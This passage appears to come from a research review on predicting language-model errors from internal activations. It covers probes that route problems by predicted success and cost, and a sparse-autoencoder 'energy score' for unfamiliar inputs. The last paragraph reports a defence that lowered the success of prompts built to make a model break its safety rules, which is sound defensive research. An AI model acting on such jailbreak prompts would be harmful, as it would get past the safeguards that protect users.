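The linear probe becomes less useful as the model reasons more, possibly because success then depends on steps the model has not yet taken when the probe reads its activations. The exact figures are uncertain because one of the three sets, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems. The model solved 28 of them at high effort, so that set's AUC depends on only two failures. But a similar decline appeared on 2,975 other competition problems, where the correlation between predicted and actual success rates fell from 0.58 to 0.40. Probes that predict how hard people find those same problems were more accurate, and their correlation stayed at about 0.83.

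Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to send each problem to one of five model settings, weighing predicted success against price. On a standard mathematics benchmark, this matched the accuracy of the best setting at about 30% of its cost. However, the activations did not always add much. For one programming model, a classifier that used only the words of the question had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.81 for the linear probe.

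Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on programming. Huang and colleagues' results give some reason for caution, because their similar probes at the last token of the prompt had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.96 on familiar prompts but 0.44 to 0.86 under distribution shift.

### Detecting unfamiliar prompts

A system could also skip the question of correctness and ask only whether a prompt is unlike the training data. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, do this with sparse autoencoders. Their *energy score* for activations x is

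F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

Here x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, s is the median reconstruction error on its training data, z_i is the strength of feature i, and p_i is the fraction of training examples on which that feature is active. A feature active on 1% of the training examples adds 4.6 times its strength to the score, and one active on 10% adds 2.2 times. The score is high when the autoencoder reconstructs the activations badly or uses rare features to reconstruct them.

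Suresh and colleagues trained a small language model on simple stories without spelling mistakes. When they added typing errors to new stories, the number of active features in one layer rose almost linearly with the number of errors, and was nearly 30% higher when every word contained one. With errors in half the words, the average energy score rose from 527.9 to 568.7. With errors in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped a good deal with those of clean text, so the score is poor at separating mildly unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

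Typing errors also lower accuracy, as Haller and colleagues' results for truth would suggest. Misspelling only 5% of the words in MMLU questions reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0% and GPT-4o mini's from 82.1% to 74.9%. But GPT-4o mini lost only another six points when the share of misspelt words rose from 5% to 75%, so its errors did not increase in proportion to the unfamiliarity of the text. A model can answer an unfamiliar question correctly and a familiar one wrongly, and the energy score does not distinguish these cases. Counterfactual simulation is meant to distinguish them, but it can be used only for tasks whose algorithm is known.

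Suresh and colleagues went beyond predicting errors and tried to reduce them. They trained small additions to Llama's weights that pull its features on unfamiliar inputs towards their average on familiar ones. For prompts designed to make the model break its safety rules, they pulled the features of successful attacks towards those of failed attacks. The attack success rate on new prompts fell from 46% to 7%, with hardly any loss on MMLU. When they applied the same method to questions about passages containing speech-recognition errors, accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. Accuracy on the clean versions of the passages rose almost as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so most of the improvement was not specific to unfamiliar text.
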